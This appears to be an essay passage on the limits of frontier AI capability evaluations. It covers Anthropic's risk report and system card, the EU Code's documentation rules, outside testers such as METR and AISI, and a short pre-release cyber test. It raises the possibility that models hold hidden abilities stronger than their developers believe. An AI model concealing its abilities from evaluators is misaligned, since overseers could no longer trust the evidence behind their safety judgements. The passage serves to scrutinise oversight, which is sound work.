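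Anthropic publishes a good deal about its reasoning. In its August *Risk Report*, one heading claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another lists as a limitation that those abilities may be stronger than it believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous model, acknowledged some uncertainty about whether it had reached CB-2. But outsiders can't easily check the biology results. MCNAIR found that the Mythos 5.1 judgement depended heavily on exercises with human participants. The newest automated test it knew of for CB-2 dated from May 2026 and involved designing RNA sequences. An automated test can be rerun whenever someone publishes a better scaffold, but repeating an exercise with experts requires recruiting them again.

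The EU's approach gives regulators more information than the public gets. The European Commission says the Code focuses on documentation for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the models. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A regulator may therefore be able to examine the evidence for a claim when other researchers cannot.

Outside evaluators already get access to some models before release. METR and AISI both contributed testing to the Mythos 5.2 system card. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows one possible drawback of such arrangements, since OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication.

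Time is another constraint. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release and without its cyber safeguards. Twelve runs at the median length would take about 185 hours one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. Four days leave little time to read the failures, improve the scaffold and try again. This hardly matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, because it succeeded in all 12 runs. If it had failed every time, those failures would have been weak evidence that it couldn't do the task.
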